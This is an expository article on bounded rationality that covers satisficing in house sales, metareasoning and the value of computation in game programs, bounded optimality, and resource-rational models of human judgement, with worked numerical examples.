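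A seller who refuses an offer starts a new search worth 280,000 on average, so she should refuse any offer below that. This is why the best reservation price equals the best net proceeds. A satisficer who sets her level at 260,000 or 290,000 without any calculation loses 5,000 on average, less than 2 per cent. If she holds out for 298,000, she ends up on average with less than the worst offer would have brought her.

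The searcher in Stigler's model decides in advance how many prices to collect. For this house the best number of offers is six, and the highest of six averages about 285,700. After costs of 12,000, that leaves about 273,700, even if all six buyers are willing to wait. The satisficers with minimums of 260,000 and 290,000 both do slightly better because they stop when a good offer arrives.

### Whether satisficing is optimisation with search costs included

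The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects Stigler's work with the economists' view that people are optimisers once we account for their limits. On this view, the seller who accepts 281,000 has recognised that further search would cost more than it is worth.

Radner's *Satisficing* explains that when the searcher knows the distribution of offers and each offer costs the same to obtain, the optimal rule is exactly an aspiration level. A satisficer whose level happens to be 280,000 therefore makes the same choices as the optimiser, and nobody could tell them apart from a record of the offers they accepted and refused. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) extends the result on the optimal rule to searchers who can choose among several sources of offers, each with its own known distribution.

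But the result shows only that 280,000 is the best level, and a seller could choose many others. To calculate the best level, the seller must know the cost of getting an offer, the distribution of offers and how to solve the problem. Without the calculation, finding it takes luck, advice or long practice, and few people sell enough houses to learn that way.

Mistakes about the cost do little harm here. A seller who thinks each offer costs 500 will hold out for 290,000, and one who thinks it costs 8,000 will settle for 260,000. Each is wrong by a factor of four and loses 5,000. This helps explain how rough aspiration levels can serve people well, but it also means that good results are weak evidence that anyone has optimised.

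The two accounts appear to differ over what happens when offers disappoint. The optimiser in the table never lowers the minimum she will accept, and McMillan and Rothschild point out that such a searcher never accepts an opportunity she has once refused. Simon's seller may turn down 270,000 in March and take 265,000 in June. But a falling minimum is not enough to tell the two apart, because a deadline would also lower the optimiser's. If she can collect at most four offers, she can work backwards from the last to find that she should accept no less than about 265,700 from the first buyer, 259,500 from the second and 248,000 from the third, and take whatever the fourth offers. Simon worked out a rule of this kind in his appendix, and remarked that using it requires almost complete information about the offers to come.

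### When the seller does not know the market

Mistakes about the distribution of offers can be much more expensive. Suppose the market has weakened and offers now fall between 180,000 and 280,000. A seller who still holds out for 280,000, the best minimum to set under her old beliefs, never sells and pays 2,000 for every offer she refuses.

Simon thought that a seller without the relevant information would set her price quite high, watch the offers and gradually adjust. Suppose she starts at 290,000 and lowers her price by 5,000 after each refusal. In the original market, she nets about 277,000 on average, within 3,000 of the optimum. In the weak market, she nets about 250,000, while a fully informed seller could expect at most 260,000. The same rule gives a tolerable result in both markets without her estimating any probabilities. She would do worse with a badly chosen starting price or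 step, and nothing in Simon's account guarantees that she will choose well.

A defender of optimisation can reply that a rational seller would learn as well. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, modelled this learning for a buyer who collects prices from shops. He thought it absurd to suppose that shoppers know the distribution of prices or behave as if they did. His searcher begins with probabilities for the possible distributions, revises them by Bayes' rule after each price, and works out the best plan for every sequence of prices that might follow. As the search continues without success, the searcher generally becomes willing to accept worse prices. Simon's adjustment goes in the same direction, which supports the claim that satisficing approximates an optimum.

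The resemblance is incomplete, since Rothschild also found that the best rule may have no single threshold. Suppose a seller does not know whether she lives in a quiet town, where every offer is 240,000 or 250,000, or in a booming one, where every offer is 260,000 or 300,000, with equal chances in each case. If she is offered 250,000, she knows that the town is quiet and that she will not do better, so she should accept. If she is offered 260,000, she knows that the town is booming. Another offer would cost her 2,000 and have an even chance of being 40,000 higher, so she should refuse. She could not make both choices using an aspiration level fixed in advance, because if 250,000 meets the level, so does 260,000.

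In a study of 628 used-car dealers, Florian Artinger and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that 97 per cent used some form of satisficing. Most started in the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3 per cent if the car had not sold after 24 days. This rule can produce what Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox", in which two nearly identical cars on the same lot carry different prices because one arrived earlier. A dealer who had learned from the older car that demand was weak would have reason to mark down both. The pattern therefore favours a process model in which dealers follow the rule, although competition may have tuned the rule's settings. Dealers with more competitors nearby, for instance, waited less time before cutting prices.

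Radner proposed that theorists study how satisficing performs, without first finding the optimum for every complicated problem. In one of his models, a manager oversees several activities, each of which tends to improve while she works on it and to decline while she doesn't. She always works on whichever is doing worst. Radner reports that if any way of dividing her effort has a chance of keeping all the activities above a minimum level for ever, this one does too.

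### Substantive and procedural rationality

Simon later argued that economists and psychologists used "rational" to mean different things. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he called behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to the agent's goals, given the conditions and constraints, regardless of anything else about the agent. For a seller who wants to maximise expected net proceeds in the first market above, the substantively rational reservation price is 280,000, whether or not the seller knows anything about probability.

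Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. A seller who holds out for 280,000 because 28 is her lucky number acts in a substantively rational way but follows a poor procedure. Another seller, who asks what similar houses have sold for, starts high and comes down as offers arrive, may settle for 265,000 and still be procedurally rational.

The distinction matters most when nobody can compute the best answer. Simon's example was a travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through many cities. A computer could in principle find it by checking every route, but as cities are added the number of routes soon becomes too large to check. Simon argued that for such problems a theory of rationality has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions, because advice to take the best route is useless to someone who cannot find it.

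He answered the claim about search costs in the same way. He granted that one can formally describe satisficing as optimisation by adding a cost of computation and calculating the best point to stop. But the theorist who does this has switched from studying the best solution to studying practicable ways of reaching a reasonable one. The description also doesn't help the seller unless she can do the new calculation, and she would then have to decide how long to spend on it.

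Simon's answer does not refute the as-if claim where the conditions of the search theorem hold. A model of optimising sellers may accurately predict how house prices respond to higher search costs, even if no seller optimises. But it would be unreliable for predicting how a seller reacts to a market she has misjudged, because her reaction depends on the procedure she uses.

### Turning down a better price

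So far, the seller has settled for less than the best offer because she could not find the best one, or could not find it without too much effort or expense. In the 1980s, the American philosopher Michael Slote made the bolder claim that it can be rational to take less than the best for its own sake. In one of his examples, a house seller who is moving away sets what she considers a good price, although she could probably get more. She isn't worried that the house won't sell or deterred by the effort of asking for more, and she isn't so rich that extra money would mean nothing to her. She is content with a good price. In another example, someone who has had a good lunch turns down a free snack he would enjoy, because he is fine as he is.

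Slote argued that we do not ordinarily find such people irrational and may even admire their moderation. He also resisted the suggestion that they must secretly be maximising something else, such as peace of mind. That suggestion risks being trivial, as in the mouse example.

The philosopher Philip Pettit replied to Slote in 1984. Suppose the seller receives two offers on the same afternoon, one of 285,000 and one of 295,000, both above her level of 280,000 and alike in every other way she cares about. The extra 10,000 gives her a reason to take the higher offer, and she has no reason to prefer the lower. Taking the lower one seems irrational, since she prefers the higher by her own standards and would lose nothing by taking it. Simon's seller takes the highest satisfactory offer of the day, so Pettit's objection does not apply to Simon's theory.

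Slote could answer that having a reason to do something need not make it irrational to do otherwise. Many people think something similar about morality, where a heroic rescue may be best without being a duty. But heroism is usually considered optional because it demands a sacrifice, and taking the higher offer demands none. The seller who takes 285,000 therefore still has to explain what counts in favour of doing so.

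Her position is stronger if her end was never to get as much money as possible. Suppose she wanted only enough to buy a particular flat, either offer would cover it, and she has no use for the rest. The two offers then serve her end equally well, and even the standard theory permits her to take either. Slote's own seller does have a use for the extra money, so this defence does not apply to her. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum has developed a different defence, which starts from ends that do not specify exactly how much is enough.

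## How a program decides how long to think

Unlike a house seller, who has to wait to find out what the next offer will be, a chess program already has all the facts it needs. The rules and the position on the board determine how good each move is, so a player with unlimited computing power could calculate it. But a real program has limited time, and examining each line of play uses some of it. If the time runs out, the program loses.

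Computer scientists call the choice of a move the object-level problem. The metalevel problem is to choose which lines to examine and when to stop, and reasoning about it is called metareasoning. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson applied the theory of the value of information to computation itself. In the same year the British statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way. Good later gave the name "Type II rationality" to "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality is the ordinary kind, which leaves out deliberation costs. In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a theory of how to choose computations.

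### What a search is worth

Suppose that a program estimates move A at 0.5 and move B at 0.4, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss 0. A deeper search would reveal that B is really worth either 0.8 or 0, with equal chance. Without the search, the program plays A and expects 0.5. With it, the program plays B after a good result and A after a bad one, so before searching it can expect

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

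The search raises the expected result by 0.15, so it is worth running if its time costs less than 0.15. The cost is on the same scale as the moves, and measures how much the program's prospects suffer from having less time later in the game. If the cost is 0.05, the search has a net value of 0.10. If the cost is 0.20, the net value is −0.05 and the program should play A at once. For a program that will stop after one search, the general formula is

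value of computation = E[max μ′(a)] − max μ(a) − cost,

where μ(a) is the current estimate of move a, μ′(a) is the estimate after the search, "max" picks the highest estimate among the moves, and E averages over the possible results of the search.

The table shows the formula's value, before costs, for four searches the program might run from the same starting estimates. Each search has two equally likely results.

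| What the search can reveal | Expected result after it | Gain before costs |
|---|---|---|
| B is worth 0.8 or 0 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| B is worth 0.48 or 0.32 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A is worth 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| A is worth 0.55 or 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |

The second and fourth searches would make the program's estimates more accurate, but they are worthless because the program would play A whatever the results.

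The value of examining a move also depends on the other moves available. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one move is worth 1.5 or −1.5 and another 1.75 or 0.25, each with equal chance, and finding out the true value of either lowers the program's final score by 0.2. If the only other move is hopeless, the program should start by examining the first move, because it might beat the second move's average of 1. If the only other move has a known value of 1, the program should start with the second. A program therefore cannot decide where to look first by giving each move a fixed score.

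Hay and colleagues criticise a method that was popular in programs for the board game Go. Programmers borrowed it from the problem of a gambler choosing among several slot machines, who loses money whenever he tries a bad one. Simulating a game that starts with a bad move takes no more computation than simulating one that starts with a good move, so the borrowed method examines moves that look poor too rarely. It also has no rule for when to stop, because the gambler in the original problem plays for ever.

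### Two searches that are useless alone

The formula above assumes that the program will act straight after the search. Suppose move B leads to a chess ending in which the result depends on who runs out of spare pawn moves first. B is worth 0.8 if the total number of spare moves is odd and 0 if it is even. The program can count the spare moves on the left or the right of the board, and each count subtracts 0.05 from the value of the outcome. The number on each side is equally likely to be odd or even.

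Counting only the left side or only the right gives the program no information about the total, so its estimate of B stays at 0.4. A program that evaluates one search at a time therefore gives each search a value of −0.05 and plays A. Counting both sides would give it the total and raise the expected result from 0.5 to 0.65. Subtracting 0.10 for the two searches leaves a net gain of 0.05, which the program misses.

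The correct definition of a computation's value has to account for the computations that follow it. *Learning to select computations* (2017), following Russell and Wefald, defines this value as the expected improvement in the decision from running the computation and then continuing optimally, minus the penalty for the whole sequence of computations. By this definition, the value of counting the left side is 0.05, because the program will go on to count the right.

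Computations that are useless alone are common, and not only in contrived cases like the one with odd and even numbers. When one move's estimated value is well above the others', a single simulated game rarely changes the ranking, although a hundred might. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule may stop computing before the optimal policy would, but never continues when the optimal policy would stop. In their tests on choices among 25 options, the one-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change the choice, and making simulations faster then brought little further improvement. A rule that considered any number of simulations of the same option did much better. It would also solve the chess ending, where both counts concern move B.

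Even imperfect metareasoning can help. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), used the one-step assumption in a program for the board game Othello, although they showed that the assumption is untenable in general. The program soundly beat a standard search method that judged positions by the same formula, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Hay and colleagues modified a strong Go program of the time so that it chose simulations by their estimated value, stopped when that value fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of its games against the original method. The advantage was smaller when simulations were very scarce, because stopping early led to poor moves, and when they were plentiful, because a few more made little difference.

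On average, an optimal program also runs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. In the chess ending, perfect information is worth 0.15, so if each computation lost 0.01, the average could not exceed 15. Individual runs can exceed this limit. Suppose that A wins half the time, that B wins either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal chance, and that the program simulates games that start with B. If the utility lost to each simulation is small enough, the program should stop only when wins and losses differ by two. Wins and losses could alternate for any length of time, so no number of simulations is certain to be enough, although the probability that the program never stops is zero.

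### Deciding how to decide

So far, we have assumed that the program's metareasoning takes no time. But to calculate 0.15, the program has to list what the search might reveal, attach probabilities and do the sum. Applying the correct definition takes far more work, because the program has to compare the best ways of continuing after every possible result. Ten different searches can be run in over 3.6 million orders. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the metalevel problem is often harder than the problem of choosing a move.

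If metareasoning takes computation, the program ought to work out how much of it to do, but working that out takes computation too. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the same difficulty, explaining that optimising at the metalevel takes a great deal of computation and that managing this optimally would require another reasoner above it. Philosophers call this the regress problem.

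A small example shows how the stakes can change from one level to the next. Suppose that searching move B takes time worth 0.05 in half of the positions and 0.20 in the other half. A program that always searches gains 0.10 in the first half and loses 0.05 in the second, an average gain of 0.025. A program that first finds out how long the search will take, and searches only in the first half, gains 0.05 on average. Finding out is therefore worth 0.025. If it takes time worth 0.02, the program comes out ahead by 0.005. But a third calculation, to establish whether finding out is worthwhile, would wipe out this gain if it took time worth more than 0.005. The program should therefore stop adding levels almost immediately, though we can see this only because our own calculations used none of its time.

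Because of the regress, an agent that had to finish reasoning at each level before starting on the level below would never make a move. The regress is also a problem for the theory of Type II rationality. A theorist who counts the computation used in thinking about moves, but not the computation used in deciding how long to think, has still assumed an agent with unlimited computing power, only one level higher.

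### Ways of stopping the regress

In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman argued that a theorist can model the entire hierarchy at once. Under suitable conditions the hierarchy has a fixed point, where adding another level of deliberation no longer changes what the agent does. For example, a program might plan to search for ten seconds, shorten the search to eight after reviewing that plan, and leave it at eight after every further review. The theorist can then consistently describe the program as optimising with all of its deliberation taken into account. This answers the threat to the theory. It is less helpful to the program, which may still have no way to find the fixed point with little computation, so Lipman's result is best understood as support for an as-if model.

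The philosopher Holly Smith asked in the same year whether deciding how to decide leads to a regress. It may not, because a decision can be rational even if the agent hasn't first established that it is. If playing A at once is the best use of the program's time, a program that does so has acted well, even if it never compared playing at once with searching. Only a stronger requirement, that every rational choice must follow from a prior rational choice of method, leads to paralysis, and we have no good reason to accept it. People often make sensible decisions without first choosing a method. But telling an agent that some stopping point is right does not help it decide when to stop.

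Engineers end the regress with a rule that the program applies without evaluating it. Hay and colleagues' Go program stopped when a further simulation was worth less than one millionth of a win. The experimenters had chosen this threshold beforehand by trying several values over thousands of games. A program can also acquire such a rule by learning which computations have led to better decisions. Either way, most of the metareasoning takes place in advance and does not have to be repeated for each game. This has the same disadvantage as the traveller's habit, because a threshold that suits a slow tournament may be far too low for a game with one minute on the clock.

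This reply raises the question of how to justify a rule of thumb that will sometimes stop too early or too late, and Type II rationality cannot answer it. Russell and Subramanian observe that if we consider each decision separately, it is hard to see how a Type II rational agent could justify any search but the best one available. The justification has to come from how well the rule does over many decisions.

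### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed to optimise over programs. They contrasted their standard with three others:

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, with no delay for computation.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually arrives at what would have been the right choice when it began. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
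- A metalevel rational agent is Good's Type II, which uses the best possible sequence of computations for each decision.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs a program that does at least as well as any other program its machine could run.

Formally, a bounded-optimal program for a machine M is a program l that maximises

V(l) = p(E₁)U(l, M, E₁) + p(E₂)U(l, M, E₂) + …

among all the programs that M can run. E₁, E₂ and so on are the environments that the agent might face, p gives their probabilities, and U is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in that environment. Time needs no separate term, because a program that thinks for too long has a worse history.

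Some program always meets this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, though that number has more than 20 million digits. A small fraction of them play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules, which makes it bounded-optimal. Nobody knows which one it is, and Russell and Subramanian turned to a simpler machine.

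Their machine reads the postcode on each letter and drops the letter into a bin. It has to deal with each letter before the next one arrives, and it cannot predict when that will be. The machine can run several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. Suppose a fast network takes 1 second and reads 60 per cent of postcodes correctly, while a slow one takes 3 seconds and reads 90 per cent. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within 10 seconds. If it arrives before the machine has a reading, the machine rejects the current letter.

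| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.9 × 60% = 54% |
| Slow network only | 0.7 × 90% = 63% |
| Fast network, then slow network | 0.3 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 72% |

The sequence does best because the machine has a rough answer ready if the next letter comes early and a better one if it comes late. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, with 40 networks to choose from, the best sequence outperformed the best single network on the same hardware by about 7 per cent at the most favourable rate of arrival. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable. When the deadline is known, the machine needs only the most accurate network that will finish in time.

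The sorter runs its networks in a fixed order until the next letter arrives, then uses the best answer it has, so it never works out how long to think about a letter. The designer does the optimising, with an algorithm that runs before the machine handles any mail. The designer also supplies the end. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, and the machine need not represent it. They also show how a learning algorithm could find nearly optimal sequences from experience, but that algorithm is also outside the sorter. They leave open what bounded optimality would mean for an agent that has to use its own limited time to learn.

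The regress has therefore moved from the machine to its designer, who must decide how long to spend looking for a good program. The move is still worthwhile, because a designer can spend a month on a program that will sort millions of letters. It also changes what "optimal" means, since the sorter's program may be the best for letters in general even if a different order of networks would have been better for a particular letter.

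Since the exact optimum is sensitive to details of the machine and the deadline, Russell and Subramanian defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. They also described a way to build such a program for an unknown deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. If the real deadline is 7 seconds, the runs up to and including the 8-second one take 15 seconds in all on the original machine, so a machine four times as fast finishes them in under 4 seconds. Since each deadline is double the last, a factor of four is always enough to match a program whose designer knew the deadline. The result depends on already having the best program for each known deadline.

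### Whether anyone could find the best program

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have raised a more basic difficulty. Theorists often turn to bounded procedures because perfect rationality is intractable, meaning that the time it requires grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic agent could solve the larger cases. But finding the best bounded procedure may be just as intractable as the original problem.

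This objection is most damaging to theories of natural minds. The mail sorter has an engineer to choose its program, but if a mind runs the best program its brain allows, evolution or learning must have found that program, and they too have limited time. Calling the optimisation "as-if" does not meet Icard's demand for a process that could plausibly have led to the optimum.

The best program is sometimes easy to find, as it is for the mail sorter. With 40 networks, there are about a trillion sequences worth considering, even after we exclude those that run a worse network after a better one. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best of them in something like a million steps, because it builds long sequences from the best shorter ones. This method depends heavily on the simplicity of the task, in which each letter is a separate problem and the networks do not use one another's results.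 John Binder showed that even for this task, if the algorithm can learn about the deadline only by querying its probability at one time after another, the number of queries can grow exponentially in the worst case. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer classes of program.

A proof of intractability usually concerns the worst cases of a general problem, and the cases an agent meets may be easier. Such a proof also need not rule out finding a program that is good but not the best. But anyone who relies on these points has to specify what makes the agent's cases easier, and whether a good program is close enough to the best for the theory's predictions to hold. Until someone does, the objection undermines the assumption that real agents are boundedly optimal, though it doesn't affect the definition of bounded optimality.

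Psychologists can use the definition without that assumption. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) derive the best program for a hypothetical mind and compare its behaviour with what people do. They use the optimisation as a theorist's tool and do not claim that people carry it out. A mismatch is evidence that they have misdescribed the mind's limits, goals or environment, or that the mind is not well adapted to them.

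### Whether limits change what is rational

Suppose that searching move B would take time worth 0.20, so the program plays A without running the search. B is in fact worth 0.8. A logically omniscient player would know this, because it follows from the rules and the position. We could therefore call playing A a mistake and excuse the program because it had too little time, or we could conclude that the program did what it should have done given its limits.

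Defenders of the ideal often compare it to a physical model without friction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* explains their reasoning using consistency of belief. Nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, since just 140 independent beliefs give about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years to check. But a thoughtful adult checks more than a small child does, and seems more rational for it. On this view, we are rational to the extent that we come close to the ideal. The article also reports that the comparison is weak in one respect, because physicists later add friction back and regard the result as an improvement, whereas many philosophers treat conclusions about ideal agents as final.

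Another problem with approximating the ideal is that coming closer to it in one respect can make an agent worse off. If the chess program searches for longer, it will choose moves more like an ideal player's, but if it searches for too long, it will lose on time. The value of computation determines which respects matter, whereas the advice to approximate the ideal does not specify them.

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that the standard of rationality should include an agent's limits. Nobody is required to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone who could do it. He holds that mental limits and costs matter in the same way. On a weak reading, ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible kinds of assessment, and a complete account needs both. On a strong reading, there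 is only one kind of rationality, and it depends on the agent's limits. Thorstad favours the strong reading but leaves the weak one open.

Thorstad has the better case about what the program should do. The expected benefit of the search didn't justify the computation it required, so skipping it was not a mistake that needs excusing. The ideal is still useful as a measure. We need it to calculate the value of perfect information, which helps us set a limit on worthwhile thinking or decide whether to buy a faster computer. We can use it this way without saying that the program ought to have played B.

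A puzzle remains about the move itself, because it can seem rational for a limited agent to follow a procedure that sometimes produces irrational acts. Thorstad (2022) discusses this puzzle together with the regress in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*. One response is to weaken the norms for acts until they permit the act. Another is to count an act as rational if the deliberation that produced it was rational, much as Simon did with procedural rationality. Thorstad prefers to judge the procedure and the act separately. We can then say both that the program was right to skip the search and that B was the better move.

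Jennifer Carr objects that theories of bounded rationality have no principled way to choose which limits to hold fixed. They usually make allowances for a slow processor or a small memory, but not for overconfidence or a bad rule of thumb. If every limit counted, each agent would be doing the best it could, and nobody would be irrational. Thorstad answers that we should hold fixed only the agent's cognitive architecture, the features of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks, such as working memory capacity. Overconfidence and bad rules of thumb are not part of the architecture, because the same mind could have reasoned differently.

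Russell and Subramanian draw the same line in their definition, which takes the machine as given and assesses the program. The line is usually clear for a computer but harder to draw for a person, because practice can let a chess player see at a glance what once took slow calculation. Thorstad accepts that the boundary may not be perfectly sharp. He compares it to the boundary between culpable and innocent ignorance, which most philosophers believe in although they disagree about where it lies.

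## Whether people make the best use of limited thought

Lewis and colleagues apply bounded optimality to people by comparing them with the best program for a hypothetical mind. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) turned this comparison into a general method in *Resource-rational analysis*.

### Deriving a way of thinking

Resource-rational analysis explains a mental process as the best use of limited cognitive resources. It has five steps:

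1. State the problem the mind has to solve, including the goal and the environment.
2. Posit the basic operations the mind can carry out, what each one costs, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
3. Find the procedure that makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost, using only those operations.
4. Compare the procedure's predictions with people's answers and response times.
5. Revise the assumptions where the predictions fail, and repeat until the predictions or the assumptions are good enough.

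The third step looks for the procedure h with the highest value of

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of carrying out h].

Suppose a shopper can choose between two jams by price, which takes 2 seconds and gets her the one she would like better 70 per cent of the time. Reading the labels takes 20 seconds and gets her the better jam 80 per cent of the time. If the better jam is worth 50 cents more to her, reading the labels gains her 5 cents on average for 18 more seconds of thought. Reading the labels is therefore the better procedure only if her time is worth less than 10 dollars an hour.

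The shopper does not do this sum. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good procedures for most decisions, which people can simply use. The shopper then avoids the regress of deciding how to decide, but finding the best procedure may still be intractable. Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation has limits too, and don't expect people's procedures to be perfect. They call their approach a "methodological device" for turning assumptions about the mind into process models, and think it is too early to tell how resource-rational people are.

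### How many samples to take

A driver on her way to the airport must choose between a bridge and a tunnel. She knows a lot about the city's traffic, but she can't work out the exact probability that the bridge is faster. She can instead imagine how the traffic might be today and see which route would be faster. Vul, Goodman and colleagues asked in *One and Done?* (2014) how many such mental samples a person should take before acting.

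Let p be the probability, given everything the driver knows, that the bridge is faster. Each sample favours the bridge with probability p, and she takes the route that wins most of her samples. With one sample, she is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². With three, she takes the bridge with probability

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

and she is right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). Some decisions are easier than others, so Vul and colleagues average over all values of p between 0 and 1, treating them as equally likely. One sample then gives the right answer 67 per cent of the time and three give it 70 per cent of the time. Even a driver who knew p exactly would be right only 75 per cent of the time.

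Each sample takes time that the person could spend on further decisions. The table shows how many correct choices she makes in 1,000 units of time, where one unit is the time a sample takes.

| Samples per choice | Choices that are correct | Correct choices if acting takes 10 units | Correct choices if acting takes 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 67% | 60.6 | 6.60 |
| 3 | 70% | 53.8 | 6.80 |
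| 5 | 71% | 47.6 | 6.80 |

If a wrong choice loses only time, one sample is better than three until acting takes 39 units. At 100 units, five samples are slightly better than three. If a mistake instead loses as much as a correct choice gains, three samples become better than one when acting takes only 9 units, and the best number at 100 units is nine.

The model could explain why some people pull the better of two levers 70 per cent of the time when it pays out on 70 per cent of trials. They behave as if they took one sample before each pull. Vul and colleagues cite similar evidence from an experiment in which over 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test items. The group's average answers matched those of an ideal statistician who weighs every possible sorting rule by its probability. But each person's seven answers looked as if they had picked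 one or a few rules and stuck to them.

This fits the sampling model well, but it doesn't show that one sample is the best number for the levers. Someone who pulls the same lever hundreds of times could think hard once, remember the answer and never sample again. The model also assumes that people can draw samples with the right probabilities, and it leaves out the computation this requires. Johan Kwisthout and colleagues have argued that even approximate versions of such calculations can be intractable.

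### What it costs to leave a default

Icard's derivation of the softmax rule counts every departure from random choice as effort. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) allows any default policy p₀, which the agent follows if it does no thinking, and penalises departures from it.

They measure the charge by the amount of information needed to change the agent's behaviour. They assume that bringing about an event costs more the less probable it was, and that the costs of successive changes add up. Making sure of something that had a probability of 1/4 then costs as much as two steps that each make sure of something with a probability of 1/2. Only a logarithm has both properties, so the cost of making sure of an event with probability p is −(1/β) log p, where a higher β means cheaper thinking. An agent with policy p therefore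 maximises

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log[p(a)/p₀(a)],

where Σ adds up the terms for all the available actions. The first sum is the expected utility and the second is the cost of leaving the default. To find the best policy, consider

p\*(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a))/Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for U(a) and substituting the result into the agent's objective gives

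(1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σ p(a) log[p(a)/p\*(a)].

The first term does not depend on the policy. The remaining sum is a standard measure of the difference between the policy and p\*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so the best policy is p\*. If the default gives every action the same probability, p\* is the ordinary softmax rule.

For the traveller in the rain, the taxi is worth 75 and the bus 70, and we can set β at 0.2. If her default is to toss a coin, she can expect 72.5 without thinking. Always taking the taxi gives her 75, minus 3.5 for the thought required, which leaves 71.5. Taking it on 73 per cent of mornings, as the softmax rule prescribes, gives her an average of 73.7, minus 0.6 for thought, which leaves 73.1. If her default is instead to take the bus on 90 per cent of mornings, she does best by taking the taxi on only 23 per cent. A researcher could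 tell these two travellers apart by making the bus and the taxi equally good, since the first would then choose each half of the time and the second would still take the bus on 90 per cent of mornings.

Ortega and Braun also connect β to sampling. An agent might draw options at random from its default, keep the best one so far and stop when its time runs out. With ten equally likely options, one draw has a 10 per cent chance of finding the best and ten draws have a 65 per cent chance, so more draws have much the same effect as a higher β. An agent like this avoids the regress because it never reasons about its own limits, although an observer can describe it as trading utility against computation.

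The formula has a physical basis, since squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box takes work proportional to −log p. But physics does not determine the value of β for a brain, and Ortega and Braun leave open how their costs relate to the time and memory that a computation uses. Another problem is that the default can depend on how the options are divided. Suppose that the bus company paints half of its buses blue and the traveller treats red and blue buses as separate options, each with the same default probability as the taxi. With β at 0.2, her use of the taxi falls from 73 to 58 per cent, although nothing she cares about has changed. The modeller can avoid this by letting the two kinds of bus share one default probability, but the formula does not require it.

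### Estimates that stop short

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. People then gave their own estimates, which were too close to the number on the wheel. To explain this anchoring effect, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are given, the anchor, and don't adjust far enough from it.

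Stopping early can be best if adjusting takes time. Suppose an estimate starts 8 minutes from the truth and each adjustment halves the remaining error. The penalty is 10 points for each minute of error and 15 points for the time each adjustment takes. The total penalty is 80 points with no adjustment, 55 with one, 50 with two and 55 with three. The best procedure therefore stops after two, leaving an error of 2 minutes toward the anchor. Doubling the penalty for error would raise the best number of adjustments to three, while doubling the penalty for time instead would lower it to one.

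Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested these two effects by varying the penalties for time and error. Participants saw ten past departure times of a bus and predicted when a passenger would leave, given when he had reached the stop. Each prediction could earn 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 for every unit of error, both or neither. In the first experiment, with 24 people after exclusions, participants supplied their own starting points. In the second, with 43, they first judged whether the passenger would leave before or after a stated time. The table shows how far their estimates moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time.

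| Costs in the round | Own anchor | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor error | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted most when only errors were penalised and least when only time was. Giving people a later anchor also raised their average prediction from about 10 minutes to 12, which supports the idea that people start from an anchor.

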